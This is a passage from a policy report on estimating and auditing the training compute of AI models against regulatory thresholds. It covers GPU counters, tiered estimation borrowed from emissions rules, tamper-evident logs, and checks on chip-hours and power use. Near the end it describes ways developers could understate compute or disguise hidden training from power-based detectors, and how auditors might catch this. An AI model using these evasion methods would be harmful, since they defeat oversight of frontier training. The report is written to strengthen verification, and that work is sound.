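Counters also have known errors. Matrix units work on blocks of a fixed size, and the software fills incomplete blocks with zeros, which adds operations to the count. In tests on large matrices with convenient dimensions, these extra operations averaged 2 to 3 percent, with a maximum of about 9 percent. The Commission's list of exclusions does not mention padding operations, so a developer should include them. Counters also miss work outside the matrix units, but that is about 0.2 percent of the operations in a typical language-model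 layer.

Number formats are harder to account for, because the counter registers a busy cycle the same way for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. To convert the reading into operations, the developer needs to know what share of operations used each format. If an H100 does half its operations in 16 bits and half in 8, the right peak is the harmonic mean of the two formats' peaks, about 1,319 trillion FLOP per second. Using the ordinary average of 1,484 trillion would make the declaration 12.5 percent too high.

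### Busy time and utilisation

Common monitoring tools show a figure labelled "GPU utilisation", which Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines as the percentage of time in which at least one kernel, a small program that runs on the chip, was executing. The figure does not measure how much of the chip was in use, so a kernel that occupied just one of the H100's 132 processors for an hour would produce a reading of 100 percent.

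An H100 that runs kernels for 58 minutes of an hour has a busy time of 97 percent. If it performs 10^18 operations in that hour, its utilisation is 28 percent, because it could have performed 3.56 × 10^18 at its 16-bit peak. A developer that entered 97 percent as the utilisation in the hardware formula would declare 3.4 times its actual compute, which is effectively a Tier 1 declaration.

The monitoring tool has a more detailed measure, the share of the chip's processors that are active, but this doesn't solve the problem because, according to Nvidia's guide, a processor waiting for data from memory still counts as active. An auditor should accept only tensor activity, corrected for clock speed.

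### Model and hardware utilisation

Even a correct counter reading can include operations that the EU does not count, such as recomputation. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, distinguish two measures:

- **Model FLOP utilisation** counts only the operations that the model's forward and backward passes require.
- **Hardware FLOP utilisation** counts every operation that the chips perform, including repeats.

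With full recomputation, the chips perform about eight operations for every six that count, so hardware utilisation is a third higher than model utilisation.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 8 million H100 hours with 16-bit numbers and full recomputation, and the counters show 40 percent utilisation:

8,000,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP

Six of every eight operations count, so model utilisation is 30 percent:

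8,000,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.30 ≈ 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The model is above the EU's main threshold on the first figure and below it on the second. The Commission's guidelines allow the developer to use the second, but the developer should have to prove the deduction by showing the recomputation settings for the whole run and a profiler trace of a few steps. Otherwise it should declare the full counter total.

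Many developers will have little to deduct. Korthikanti and colleagues recommend repeating only the steps that need a lot of memory but little computation. This added 2.7 percent to the operations for a model the size of GPT-3 and 1.6 percent for one with 530 billion parameters. The Frontier Model Forum would accept any approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent, so a developer following its principles could ignore this difference.

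Engineers and regulators can reasonably disagree about which utilisation figure is right. Pedersen and colleagues describe a video-generation model whose software reported 26 percent utilisation while the counters measured 34 percent. The software had left out recomputation, and correcting the formula raised its figure to 33 percent. The corrected figure was better for engineers who want to know how hard the chips are working, but the original 26 percent was better for a declaration under the Commission's guidelines.

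### What developers would submit

Erben and colleagues list the documents that a developer should keep ready for a regulator:

1. the computing capacity allocated to each training phase, with details of the cluster
2. efficiency figures, including measured utilisation
3. the method of estimation and its assumptions
4. the duration of training
5. the model's architecture, with its parameter count and how many parameters are active

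For the hardware method, the list also includes utilisation logs for the entire run and the chip's peak throughput in the format used. The list is a good basis for estimating compute, but it is inadequate for an audit because it omits the identity of individual chips and anything that connects the logs to the finished model.

Shared chips are a problem for the logs too, because utilisation readings can't separate two processes running at once. Erben and colleagues think this is rare in the largest training runs. Operators can partly solve the problem on some Nvidia chips by splitting a chip into as many as seven separate parts, each of which the monitoring tool can report on. A developer that uses neither partitions nor separate chips should count every operation run on the shared chip.

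Logs become a problem on very large clusters. Erben and colleagues say that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, or more than 4,000 over 90 days, so the set of working chips keeps changing. Reading two counters per chip every 30 seconds would produce about 52 billion readings in that time. The researchers suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips taking part, their average utilisation and the total running time.

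Summarising the readings is sensible for the declaration, but a single average for the whole run can give the wrong total. Suppose 100,000 chips run at 40 percent utilisation for half of the time, and failures leave 50,000 running at 20 percent for the other half. The averages are 75,000 chips and 30 percent, and multiplying them gives a total 10 percent too low, because utilisation was higher when more chips were running. Hourly totals for each job would largely avoid this error and still be short enough to submit. The developer should keep the raw readings so that the auditor can recalculate a random selection of hours. This means storing 52 billion numbers, which is not difficult for a company with 100,000 chips.

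### What an auditor would check

The auditor first checks that the log is complete, because an incomplete log gives too low a total even if it is converted perfectly. This check requires an inventory of chips and an explanation for every hour that each one was available. Software already collects much of this information. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* describes a monitoring program that records each chip's serial number, unique identifier and clock speed. Suppose a developer has 2,048 chips for 30 days, or 1,474,560 chip-hours. If the scheduler assigns 1,350,000 to the training run and 60,000 to other jobs, and 40,000 were spent on repairs or idle, then 24,560 are unexplained. The auditor would try to account for those hours before going further.

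*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls a stricter form of this check "compute accounting", in which the operations in all of a data centre's workloads should add up to its total capacity. An auditor should at least sample the jobs that the developer says were unrelated, because some of them could have been part of the training run. For rented chips, the cloud provider's records can confirm the chip-hours.

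Next, the auditor has to connect the log to the released model, since a complete and accurate log might describe a different run. Developers save copies of the model's parameters during training, called checkpoints. They could record a hash of each checkpoint, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the file changes, so does its hash. The auditor could then follow the checkpoints from the start of training to the released version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a more demanding test, in which a data centre that both sides trust repeats part of the declared work. If the repeated steps lead from one checkpoint to the next, the declared work probably took place.

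Training data can provide another link. Reflection AI compiled Beam's pre-training data into a fixed file, in the exact order of training, and checked the token count before the run started. An auditor could compare such a file with the tokens in the training log. The company can also replace the unread part of the file during a run, so the auditor would need every version.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) shows how software could automate some of this. Its prototype signs and hashes records during training so that an outsider can check that the files are genuine and unchanged. It handles only classification and regression on tabular and image data, not large language model training.

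With the right records, the auditor can repeat the conversion to operations. The auditor checks the peak throughput, the maximum clock speed, the number formats and any deduction for recomputation, then compares the result with the parameter formula. Token counts also need care. In Beam's mid-training, Reflection AI filled some sequences with padding tokens that teach the model nothing, and adjusted its software to skip part of the computation for them, so counting them as ordinary tokens would overstate the compute.

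The counters need to be tested, and Nvidia supplies a program for this that puts a known load on a chip. In Nvidia's example on an A100, the program achieved about 253 trillion FLOP per second, or 81 percent of the official peak of 312 trillion, while tensor activity read 93 percent. The chip was probably running below its maximum clock speed. A log that left out clock speed would have overstated the operations by about 15 percent.

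Finally, the auditor checks that nobody has changed the log since the run. A simple method is for each entry to include a hash of the previous one, so that altering an old entry breaks every later link. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, describes a system that does this for updates to language models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a log that accepts only new entries and makes any later deletion or edit detectable. This design would also suit compute logs.

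The developer can still enter false readings in such a log, and could also rewrite the entire chain before anyone else sees it. Sending the latest hash to the auditor every day would prevent the rewriting without revealing anything about the model.

### Filling gaps

Even an honest developer's log will probably have gaps. Nvidia's monitoring and profiling tools compete for the same counters, so engineers have to pause monitoring while they profile a slow run, which leaves blanks in the log for every chip the paused program monitors. Reading too many counters at high frequency can also produce false zeros. These are worse than blanks because they can be mistaken for idle time, which would lower the average. Readings more than 30 seconds apart also lose information, because the tensor activity counter averages over 30 seconds at most.

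A reasonable rule would be to fill missing chip-hours with the full-utilisation default. The rest of the run would keep its measured values, and the declaration would still be an upper bound for the missing part. If a fraction *g* of the chip-hours is missing and actual utilisation is *u* throughout, then:

**overstatement factor = (1 − g) + g ÷ u**

| Missing chip-hours | Actual utilisation 40% | Actual utilisation 20% | Actual utilisation 10% |
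|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| 5% | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| 10% | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.90 |

With a 5 percent gap, the declaration for a run at 40 percent utilisation would be 7.5 percent too high. This excess is modest, but it could matter near a threshold. A model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be declared at 1.02 × 10^25. Leaving out the missing hours would make the declaration 5 percent too low.

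Filling the gap with the average from the rest of the run would usually be more accurate, but it would let a developer switch off the counters during its most efficient hours and declare a lower figure for them. The full-utilisation default removes that incentive. A regulator could instead accept a Tier 2 estimate for the gap if an intact training log shows how many tokens the chips processed during it.

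The rule works only if the developer knows how many chip-hours are missing. If the scheduler log has failed too, the developer should use the reserved hours from its invoices. The rule should also limit how much the developer can fill in. At 20 percent utilisation, a gap of more than about 11 percent would put the declaration outside the Commission's 30 percent margin, and at 10 percent utilisation, a 5 percent gap would do the same.

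### Logs that an outsider can trust

Most of the checks above use records from the developer's own machines, but researchers are working on evidence that a developer could not easily falsify. For example, secure areas built into chips could certify that a training run stayed below a threshold without revealing the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Nvidia's version on the H100 as the most relevant so far, but says the technique still needs research and development before governments could rely on it.

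*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting raw evidence of a cluster's activity in a way that the operator can't tamper with, but does not address undeclared chips elsewhere. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests measuring operations by using counters, examining the programs that chips run, or monitoring the chips' power use.

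External electrical sensors have produced some of the most concrete results. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a system to recognise the current that a chip draws when it is idle or answering users' questions. The system flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. However, it needs a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the system can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. The method could help an auditor check that supposedly idle chips were idle, but it does not count operations.

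No standard for auditing logs of training compute appears to have been published. Erben and colleagues list standardising measurement among the unsolved problems, and *AI Identity* reports that even for the actions of AI agents, no audit format has been widely adopted. A regulator that introduced Tier 3 now would have to write its own rules on how often to read the counters, how large a gap to allow and how long developers must keep the raw data.

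## Decide who may use the default and who must measure

A model's tier should depend on how far its training compute is from the threshold. The threshold only separates the models above it from those below, so precision matters for models near it. If a model used ten times the threshold, its developer has the same duties whether the declared figure is exact or three times too high. Emissions rules usually require the best data from the largest emitters, but that would be a poor way to assign tiers for compute.

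### The assignment rule

A rule of this kind would start every developer at Tier 1 with the full-utilisation default:

1. If the Tier 1 figure is below the threshold, the developer needs no better estimate, provided that its chip-hours are complete and it has added any work on outside hardware.
2. If the Tier 1 figure is above the threshold, the developer either accepts the duties or makes a Tier 2 estimate.
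3. If the Tier 2 estimate is below the threshold by more than its margin of error, the model counts as below. With the Commission's 30 percent margin, the estimate must be under 10^25 ÷ 1.3, or 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, for the EU's main threshold.
4. If the Tier 2 estimate is higher than that, the developer accepts the duties or measures at Tier 3. An audited Tier 3 figure is final.

A developer can always accept the duties instead of measuring, so this rule requires measurement only from developers who want to avoid the duties and whose figure is close to the threshold. The rule gives these developers several chances to get a low figure, so they should have to commit to a method before they see its result.

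No law contains this rule, and it is stricter than current EU practice. The European Commission (2025) tells providers whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP to keep monitoring their compute, even if the estimate is 9.9 × 10^24. The stricter rule requires a default of 100 percent, because a lower default could produce an estimate below the threshold for a model that is above it.

A developer with a Tier 1 figure above the threshold can quickly see whether a better estimate is likely to help:

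**break-even utilisation = threshold ÷ Tier 1 figure**

A model is below a threshold only if its chips ran below the break-even utilisation. Llama 3.1 405B has a Tier 1 figure of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so its break-even utilisation for the 10^26 threshold is 91 percent. Meta's chips ran at less than half of that, so any reasonable Tier 2 estimate would show that the model is below the threshold. Beam's pre-training and reinforcement learning come to 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP at Tier 1, so its break-even utilisation for the EU's main threshold is 12 percent. That is within the range of plausible values for the whole project, so Reflection AI would have to measure the reinforcement learning or accept the duties.

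The same comparison works in chip-hours. This table uses the H100's 16-bit peak, and the hours halve at the 8-bit peak:

| Training compute | Hours at which the default reaches it | Hours needed at 40% utilisation | Hours needed at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 28,000 | 70,000 | 140,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 281,000 | 702,000 | 1.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 million | 7.0 million | 14 million |
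| 10^26 FLOP | 28 million | 70 million | 140 million |

For the 10^25 threshold, a developer running at 40 percent utilization gains from a better estimate only if it used between 2.8 million and 7 million hours. With fewer hours, the default estimate is already below the threshold, and with more, the model is above it anyway. The laws discussed here do not use 10^24 as a threshold, but it is a convenient early warning for the EU's main threshold.

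### What accepting the duties involves

A developer that accepts the EU duties still has to report an estimate of its training compute. The European Commission asks for two significant figures, with a description of the method and any approximations. The developer should compare its estimate with the threshold before rounding, because 9.96 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 both round to 1.0 × 10^25.

The developer should also give a best estimate for any company that modifies the model.

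EU law also lets a provider notify the European Commission and argue that its model, although above the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission expects evidence about capabilities, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture and size. This route suits a model that was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but is unusually weak. A developer whose only problem is an inflated Tier 1 figure would do better to correct it.

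### The US rule for small power plants

The closest working precedent is a US rule for small power plants, 40 CFR 75.19. The Acid Rain Program normally requires power plants to measure their emissions with continuous monitors. Since 1998, the Environmental Protection Agency has let owners of low-emission gas- and oil-fired units (a unit is a single boiler or turbine) calculate them instead:

**emissions = operating hours × maximum rated heat input × default emission rate**

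The maximum rated heat input is the most fuel energy the unit can burn in an hour. The formula therefore treats every hour as if the unit ran at full power, much as Tier 1 treats every chip-hour.

Under the US rule *Optional SO2, NOX, and CO2 emissions calculation for low mass emissions (LME)* (eCFR), a unit in the Acid Rain Program qualifies for the calculation if it emits no more than 25 tons of sulphur dioxide (SO2) and less than 100 tons of nitrogen oxides (NOx) a year. A unit that is also in a summer ozone programme must also emit no more than 50 tons of NOx in the ozone season. The owner applies at least 45 days ahead and normally submits three years of emissions data. Owners can use projections for new units, and for existing units if they accept an enforceable limit on operating hours.

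The default NOx rate for gas turbines is 0.7 pounds per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat. The owner of a gas turbine rated at 500 million Btu per hour therefore reports 350 pounds for every hour of operation. The reported total reaches 100 tons after about 571 hours, or 24 days.

An owner who finds the default too high can have the unit tested. The standard test covers four levels of output, with three runs at each, and the owner generally has to use the highest of the four averages. If the turbine tests at 0.15 pounds, it can run for about 2,667 hours before it reaches the limit. The owner must repeat the test every five years, or sooner if a change to the unit or its fuel might raise emissions significantly. Until the first test is complete, the owner reports either the default rate or the highest rate the unit can reach.

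Every year the owner must show that the unit's calculated emissions are still within the limits. If they are not, the owner loses the right to use the method for that unit and has until 31 December of the year after the exceedance to install monitors and start reporting from them.

An owner who misses that deadline must report the unit's maximum potential heat input and NOx rate, along with the default rates for SO2 and carbon dioxide, for every operating hour until the monitors are certified. To return to the simple method, the owner needs at least three full years of monitored data within the limits and must certify that those years represent how the unit will run in the future.

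The rule is just as strict about missing records. If the owner doesn't know which fuel a unit burned in a given hour, the calculation uses the highest emission factor of any fuel the unit can burn. Tier 1 does the same for a developer with no record of its number formats.

### Why the EPA accepted estimates

The limit for NOx was originally 50 tons. In raising it, EPA (2002) explained that many of the affected units were unstaffed, which made monitors hard to maintain. EPA had also examined 41 units that switched from tested rates to continuous monitors. The tested rates were about 4 percent higher than the monitored rates on average, but some were lower. The two sets of data came from different periods, so the comparison is approximate.

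The EPA tolerated these occasional underestimates because the units were small. It capped all unmonitored NOx at 1 percent of the power sector's projected emissions, or 43,000 tons a year, and calculated that the new limits would bring the total to about 35,000 tons.

Under a compute threshold, a single underestimate can exempt a model that the law should cover. This is a good reason to require a margin at Tier 2, where the estimate can be too low.

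### How the EU assigns tiers in its carbon market

The EU's emissions trading system assigns tiers mainly by size. In its monitoring regulation, the European Union (2025) divides industrial installations into three categories:

| Category | Annual emissions | Normal requirement for the main fuels and materials |
|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 50,000 tonnes | At least a set minimum tier |
| B | 50,000 to 500,000 tonnes | Highest tier |
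| C | Above 500,000 tonnes | Highest tier |

An operator can use a lower tier if it shows that the required one is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive. Category C installations can drop by one level, and the others by up to two. Under the regulation, a cost is unreasonable if it exceeds the value of the extra accuracy, at €80 per tonne. For example, if a better meter would reduce the uncertainty on 100,000 tonnes of annual emissions from 5 to 2.5 percent, the benefit is 2,500 tonnes, or €200,000 a year. A regulator could not copy this test directly for compute, because there is no market price for a FLOP of uncertainty.

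Operators of installations that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year can use Tier 1 throughout, unless better accuracy takes no extra effort. They can calculate fuel use from purchase records and don't have to justify the lower tier. If an installation exceeds the limit, its operator must promptly tell the authority and submit a revised monitoring plan. But the operator can keep the simple method if it shows that emissions had not exceeded the limit in the past five reporting periods and will not do so again. The US rule has no comparable exception for a single year above the limit.

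These provisions come from the text as it stood on 1 January 2025. The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* lists a newer consolidated version from 25 May 2025, and anyone reusing a number should check that version.

### What carries over to compute

The US rule is the better model for Tier 1 because the result of the conservative calculation determines who may use that method. A power plant owner must show that the plant's emissions would be low enough even on pessimistic assumptions, but doesn't have to prove that its true emissions are low. Several of the rule's other features also carry over, with changes.

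For AI training, an enforceable limit on operating hours would become a limit on chip-hours. A developer could ask its cloud provider to stop a training job at 2.8 million H100-hours. If the job used only 16-bit numbers and no outside work, its compute could not exceed 10^25 FLOP.

The deadline for better data would have to be much shorter than the US rule's, which is one to two years after an exceedance, depending on when in the year it happens. Erben and colleagues say a large training run typically takes two to six months. Two weeks would match the AI Act's notification deadline and is enough for a Tier 2 estimate if the records already exist.

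If the developer missed the deadline, its Tier 1 figure would stand and the duties would apply. This penalty is equivalent to the maximum values in the US rule, and there is some evidence that such penalties work. When a power plant's monitor fails for a long time, the owner must fill the gap with values at or near the top of the unit's own record. The EPA reports that monitors at electric utilities worked about 95 percent of the time in the mid-1990s and more than 99 percent by 2002, although better maintenance and experience probably helped too.

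The three-year route back has no equivalent for an individual model, because cumulative compute never falls. A similar rule could apply to a developer whose chip-hour records turned out to be incomplete, which might have to use Tier 3 for its next few models before it could rely on the default again. Having one model cross the threshold is no reason to exclude a developer from the default, since the default is just as safe for its smaller models.

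### Declarations before training ends

The EU requires some declarations before a developer has final figures. The two-week period for declaring starts when a model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met". The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before they start the large pre-training run.

A developer's knowledge improves as that date approaches. Erben and colleagues set out a typical timeline, which suggests when each tier becomes possible:

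| Stage | Typical timing | Best available method |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | Tier 1, from the maximum chips and time available |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | Rough Tier 2, from planned parameters and tokens |
| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tier 2, with utilisation from the experiments |
| Committing the resources | Up to 2 weeks before | Tier 2, with the final configuration |
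| Training | Usually lasts 2–6 months | Running Tier 3 total |

They recommend notification when the developer commits its resources, because the estimate is then fairly reliable and the developer has not yet used most of the compute. If the developer commits a week before training and takes the full two weeks to notify, the regulator will hear about the run a week after it starts.

An advance Tier 1 figure is an upper bound only if the developer doesn't exceed the planned hours, so the developer should base it on the longest schedule it is considering. Erben and colleagues include both the minimum and maximum planned duration in the evidence a developer should submit.

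Some developers may stop training models in separate runs and update them continuously instead. Erben and colleagues suggest that these developers notify when they commit to a training programme that they expect to cross the threshold within a set period. A company that further trains somebody else's model would notify once the combined training compute seems reasonably certain to exceed the threshold.

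### Runs that cross the threshold midway

A developer can start below the threshold and later cross it by extending the run, adding chips or doing more reinforcement learning than it planned. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run starts, including work after release, as part of the same model's life. The compute count therefore never resets, and the provider must keep monitoring it.

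When the projected Tier 1 figure rises above the threshold, the developer would have to move up a tier or accept the duties. If it moves to Tier 3, any hours before it started measuring would count at the full-utilisation default, as gaps in a log would.

In the EU's carbon market, an operator normally needs the authority's approval to change tier. If the operator is unsure whether a change needs approval, it must use the old and new methods in parallel and keep both sets of results. A developer that moves from sampled utilisation to chip counters could likewise use both methods for a few days, so that an auditor can see whether the total changed because of the method or the training.

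A developer may need to act just as promptly when it changes number format. Under the US rule, a unit that switches to a fuel outside the simple method becomes ineligible for that method from the first hour it uses the fuel, and its owner must install monitors before the switch. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training should likewise recalculate its Tier 1 projection before the change, because the default will count compute at twice the rate for each remaining hour.

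### Logs must exist before they are needed

Developers can't recover chip-counter readings they never saved. They could rerun some steps from a saved checkpoint to estimate utilisation, but that would give a Tier 2 sample rather than a Tier 3 record. Regulators therefore need to require logs before they know whether a model will come near the threshold.

Under the US Acid Rain Program, the owner of a new power plant who wants to use the simple method must record operating hours and fuel from the first hour of commercial operation, according to the eCFR. Similarly, every AI developer that might use Tier 1 or Tier 2 should record chip-hours, number formats and token counts from the start.

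Counter logs could be compulsory once the planned Tier 1 figure passes a tenth of the threshold. For the EU's main threshold, this is 10^24 FLOP, or 281,000 H100-hours. Setting the trigger this low leaves room for later training, which can be larger than the original run. Beam's reinforcement learning took more than twice as many chip-hours as its pre-training, so a developer that looked only at the pre-training plan could badly underestimate the final total.

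### One run from start to finish

Suppose a developer has 4,096 H100s and trains a model with 16-bit numbers. It uses no recomputation, purchased data or other outside work. At full utilisation, the cluster performs 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day.

The developer plans to train for 28 days, which gives a Tier 1 figure of 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the EU's main threshold, so the developer does not need a better estimate. But the figure is well above 10^24 FLOP, so the developer saves counter logs from the first hour of training.

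**Day 20.** The results are good, and the developer decides to extend the project to 80 days. The projected Tier 1 figure rises to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a break-even utilisation of 36 percent. The default would cross the threshold on day 29. The developer has two weeks to make a Tier 2 estimate, and it uses the utilisation measured so far for pre-training and small trials for reinforcement learning:

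| Stage | Days | Tier 1 figure | Expected utilisation | Tier 2 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 60 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 38% | 7.98 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 20 | 7.0 × 10^24 | 15% | 1.05 × 10^24 |
| **Total** | **80** | **2.8 × 10^25** | | **9.03 × 10^24** |

The estimate is below the threshold, but with a 30 percent margin the actual total could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. The developer must therefore either accept the duties or measure at Tier 3. It chooses to measure, and tells the regulator it will report at once if the running total is heading above the threshold.

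**Day 60.** Pre-training ends. The logs show 39 percent utilisation, or 8.19 × 10^24 FLOP, which leaves 1.81 × 10^24 before the threshold.

By day 80, reinforcement learning has run at 18 percent and taken 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 9.45 × 10^24. After an audit, the developer declares 9.5 × 10^24, which puts the model below the threshold.

After release, the developer plans ten more days of reinforcement learning at the same utilisation. This would add 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP and bring the total to 1.008 × 10^25. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, and it will report 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

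If the developer had started its counters only on day 20, its total on day 80 would have been over the threshold instead of under it, even though the actual compute was the same. The first 20 days would count at the full-utilisation default, as 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and adding the measured 6.72 × 10^24 for the other 60 days gives 1.37 × 10^25.

The developer would not need any of this extra work for the 10^26 thresholds in California and New York, because its Tier 1 figure is only 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP even with the update.

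## Find and deter misreporting

A developer whose model is slightly above a threshold can avoid the duties by declaring slightly too little compute. At Tier 1 the rules fix utilisation, so a misleading figure has to come from the hours or the peak throughput. At Tier 2 it can come from the model details or the choice of sample, and at Tier 3 from an incomplete log. A developer could also present one project as several at any tier, or choose its tier after seeing which one gives the lowest figure.

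| | How a figure could mislead | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| **Tier 1** | Chip-hours are missing, or the peak is for the wrong chip or number format | Compare the hours with the cluster's capacity, and the chips with purchase records |
| **Tier 2** | The token or parameter count is too low, or the utilisation sample comes from slow days | Make a second estimate by another method, and let someone else pick the sample dates |
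| **Tier 3** | The log leaves out chips or periods | Match the log to a full inventory of chips |
| **Any tier** | One project looks like several | Add up the work of related companies and cloud accounts |
| **Any tier** | The developer picks the tier after seeing the results | Record the method before training starts |

A regulator with access to a model's files can count its parameters, but the files don't normally show how many tokens the model trained on. A developer that wanted to lower a Tier 2 estimate would therefore probably understate the number of tokens.

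### Reconciling chip-hours

An auditor can look for unexplained chip-hours at any tier, not only at Tier 3. A cluster of 16,384 chips running for 90 days has:

16,384 × 24 × 90 ≈ 35.4 million chip-hours

If the developer declares 30.8 million hours for its model, it has to explain the other 4.6 million. If its records show 1.8 million hours of repairs and idle time and 2 million hours of separate experiments, 0.8 million hours remain unexplained.

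The auditor then works out how much training could fit into the remaining hours. If the chips are H100s, 4.6 million hours at the 16-bit peak could supply 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is enough for a second model above the EU's main threshold, but only at 61 percent utilisation or more (half that with 8-bit numbers, because the peak doubles). The last 0.8 million hours could supply at most 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 16 bits or 5.7 × 10^24 in 8 bits, too little to train such a model alone. They could still take another of the developer's models over the threshold if it is just below.

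Tier 2 and Tier 3 declarations give operations, which the auditor has to convert back into hours. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give a formula:

**hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)**

The auditor sets the assumed utilisation high so that a developer can't hide training by using its chips more efficiently than assumed. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, an assumed utilisation of 35 percent accounts for 30.5 million GPU-hours, almost all of the 30.84 million on Meta's model card. But a developer that secretly reached 50 percent could do the same work in 21.3 million GPU-hours and use the other 9.2 million to train an undeclared model with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the auditor assumes 50 percent to rule this out, an honest developer in Meta's position can't account for 9.5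 million GPU-hours.

Baker and colleagues recognise this risk of false alarms. They suggest assuming the best utilisation developers can achieve in practice, not an extreme value, and offering technical help to those who fall short of it. Neither suggestion would help much with a run that has already finished. An auditor would do better to use measured utilisation where the developer has it and keep the high assumption for developers who don't.

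Recomputation makes the account even less certain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator that declares 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, and attributes the difference to recomputation. Repeating the whole forward pass normally adds only a third to the declared figure, so about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP would need another explanation. Baker and colleagues propose capping the ratio of performed to declared operations, which would catch this discrepancy.

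Future chips could make the hours harder to falsify. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that issue signed certificates of how long they were active or how much they computed. An auditor could add up the certificates and compare the total with a Tier 3 log, although undeclared chips would be missing from both.

### The tenfold test

Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator compare a developer's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates, and treat an implausible gap (more than tenfold) as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could also ask for the inputs to each estimate, or calculate its own estimate.

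A tenfold tolerance is too loose near a threshold. Suppose a developer has a correct hardware-based estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP but enters too few tokens and gets a parameter-based estimate of 5 × 10^24. The estimates differ by a factor of eight, so they pass the test. If the developer reports their harmonic mean, as the annex to the same study recommends, it declares 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a quarter of its actual compute and below the EU's main threshold.

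The European Commission's 30 percent margin implies a much tighter test. As with utilisation, if both estimates are within the margin, the larger can be at most about 1.86 times the smaller. Honest estimates from the different methods can differ by a factor of two, so exceeding that ratio would be a poor basis for a fine. It would be a reasonable basis for requiring an explanation, especially when the threshold lies between the two estimates.

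A gap above tenfold doesn't prove dishonesty either. Nobody had a reason to cheat on the Commission's own estimate for "Model H", yet it was about ten times what the parameter formula gives for the model that "Model H" probably describes.

According to the study, comparison also can't detect fraudulent reporting, because the developer supplies the information for both estimates. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer reports half the tokens and half the chip-hours, both estimates are halved and still agree as closely as before. The comparison therefore works best against mistakes and careless cheating. The regulator needs evidence from outside the developer's paperwork to catch false figures that are consistent with each other.

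Erben and colleagues suggest running scaling laws backwards to infer a model's training compute from its benchmark results. They think this could help with spot checks on models declared as clearly below the threshold. The method could identify a model for inspection if it is more capable than its declared compute would suggest, but better algorithms or a good teacher model could also explain its performance.

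### Energy use

The AI Act requires developers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models. Erben and colleagues propose using this data to infer chip-hours, and hence compute, if it is detailed enough. Because the Act allows estimates, a developer could calculate its energy use from its chip-hours, and the result would not be an independent check on them. The check therefore needs readings from an electricity meter.

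Even metered energy gives only a rough check on declared chip-hours. If each chip in the earlier cluster, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1 kilowatt, the declared 30.8 million hours should use 30.8 gigawatt-hours. A meter reading of 34 gigawatt-hours would then suggest 3.2 million undeclared hours. But if each chip draws 1.1 kilowatts, the declared hours alone would use about 34 gigawatt-hours. At full 16-bit speed, 3.2 million H100-hours amount to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a 10 percent error in the assumed power could hide a model at the EU's main threshold or wrongly suggest one.

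Converting energy directly into operations is harder. Baker and colleagues explain that the energy per operation depends on factors such as number format, memory traffic, clock speed and temperature. They think a model may be able to estimate it with small errors for a known workload, but a dishonest operator would misdescribe the workload.

Power readings may be more useful for identifying what kind of work the chips did. During training, a cluster alternates about once a second between calculation, which takes a lot of power, and communication, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that looks for this rhythm in simulated readings from a facility-wide meter. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of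 work in each step, hid up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the method still detected at least 87 percent of these runs over a full day. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result.

These figures are encouraging, but no one has confirmed them in a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger a false alarm. The method also doesn't count operations. It is well suited to testing a claim that the unexplained hours were spent answering users' questions.

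A small amount of hidden training can corrupt the reference recording for the current sensors described earlier. In Kimpson's experiment, including about 90 seconds of hidden training in a 28-minute calibration set made the detector miss one form of it completely, so an auditor would have to supervise the calibration closely.

### Cloud providers' records

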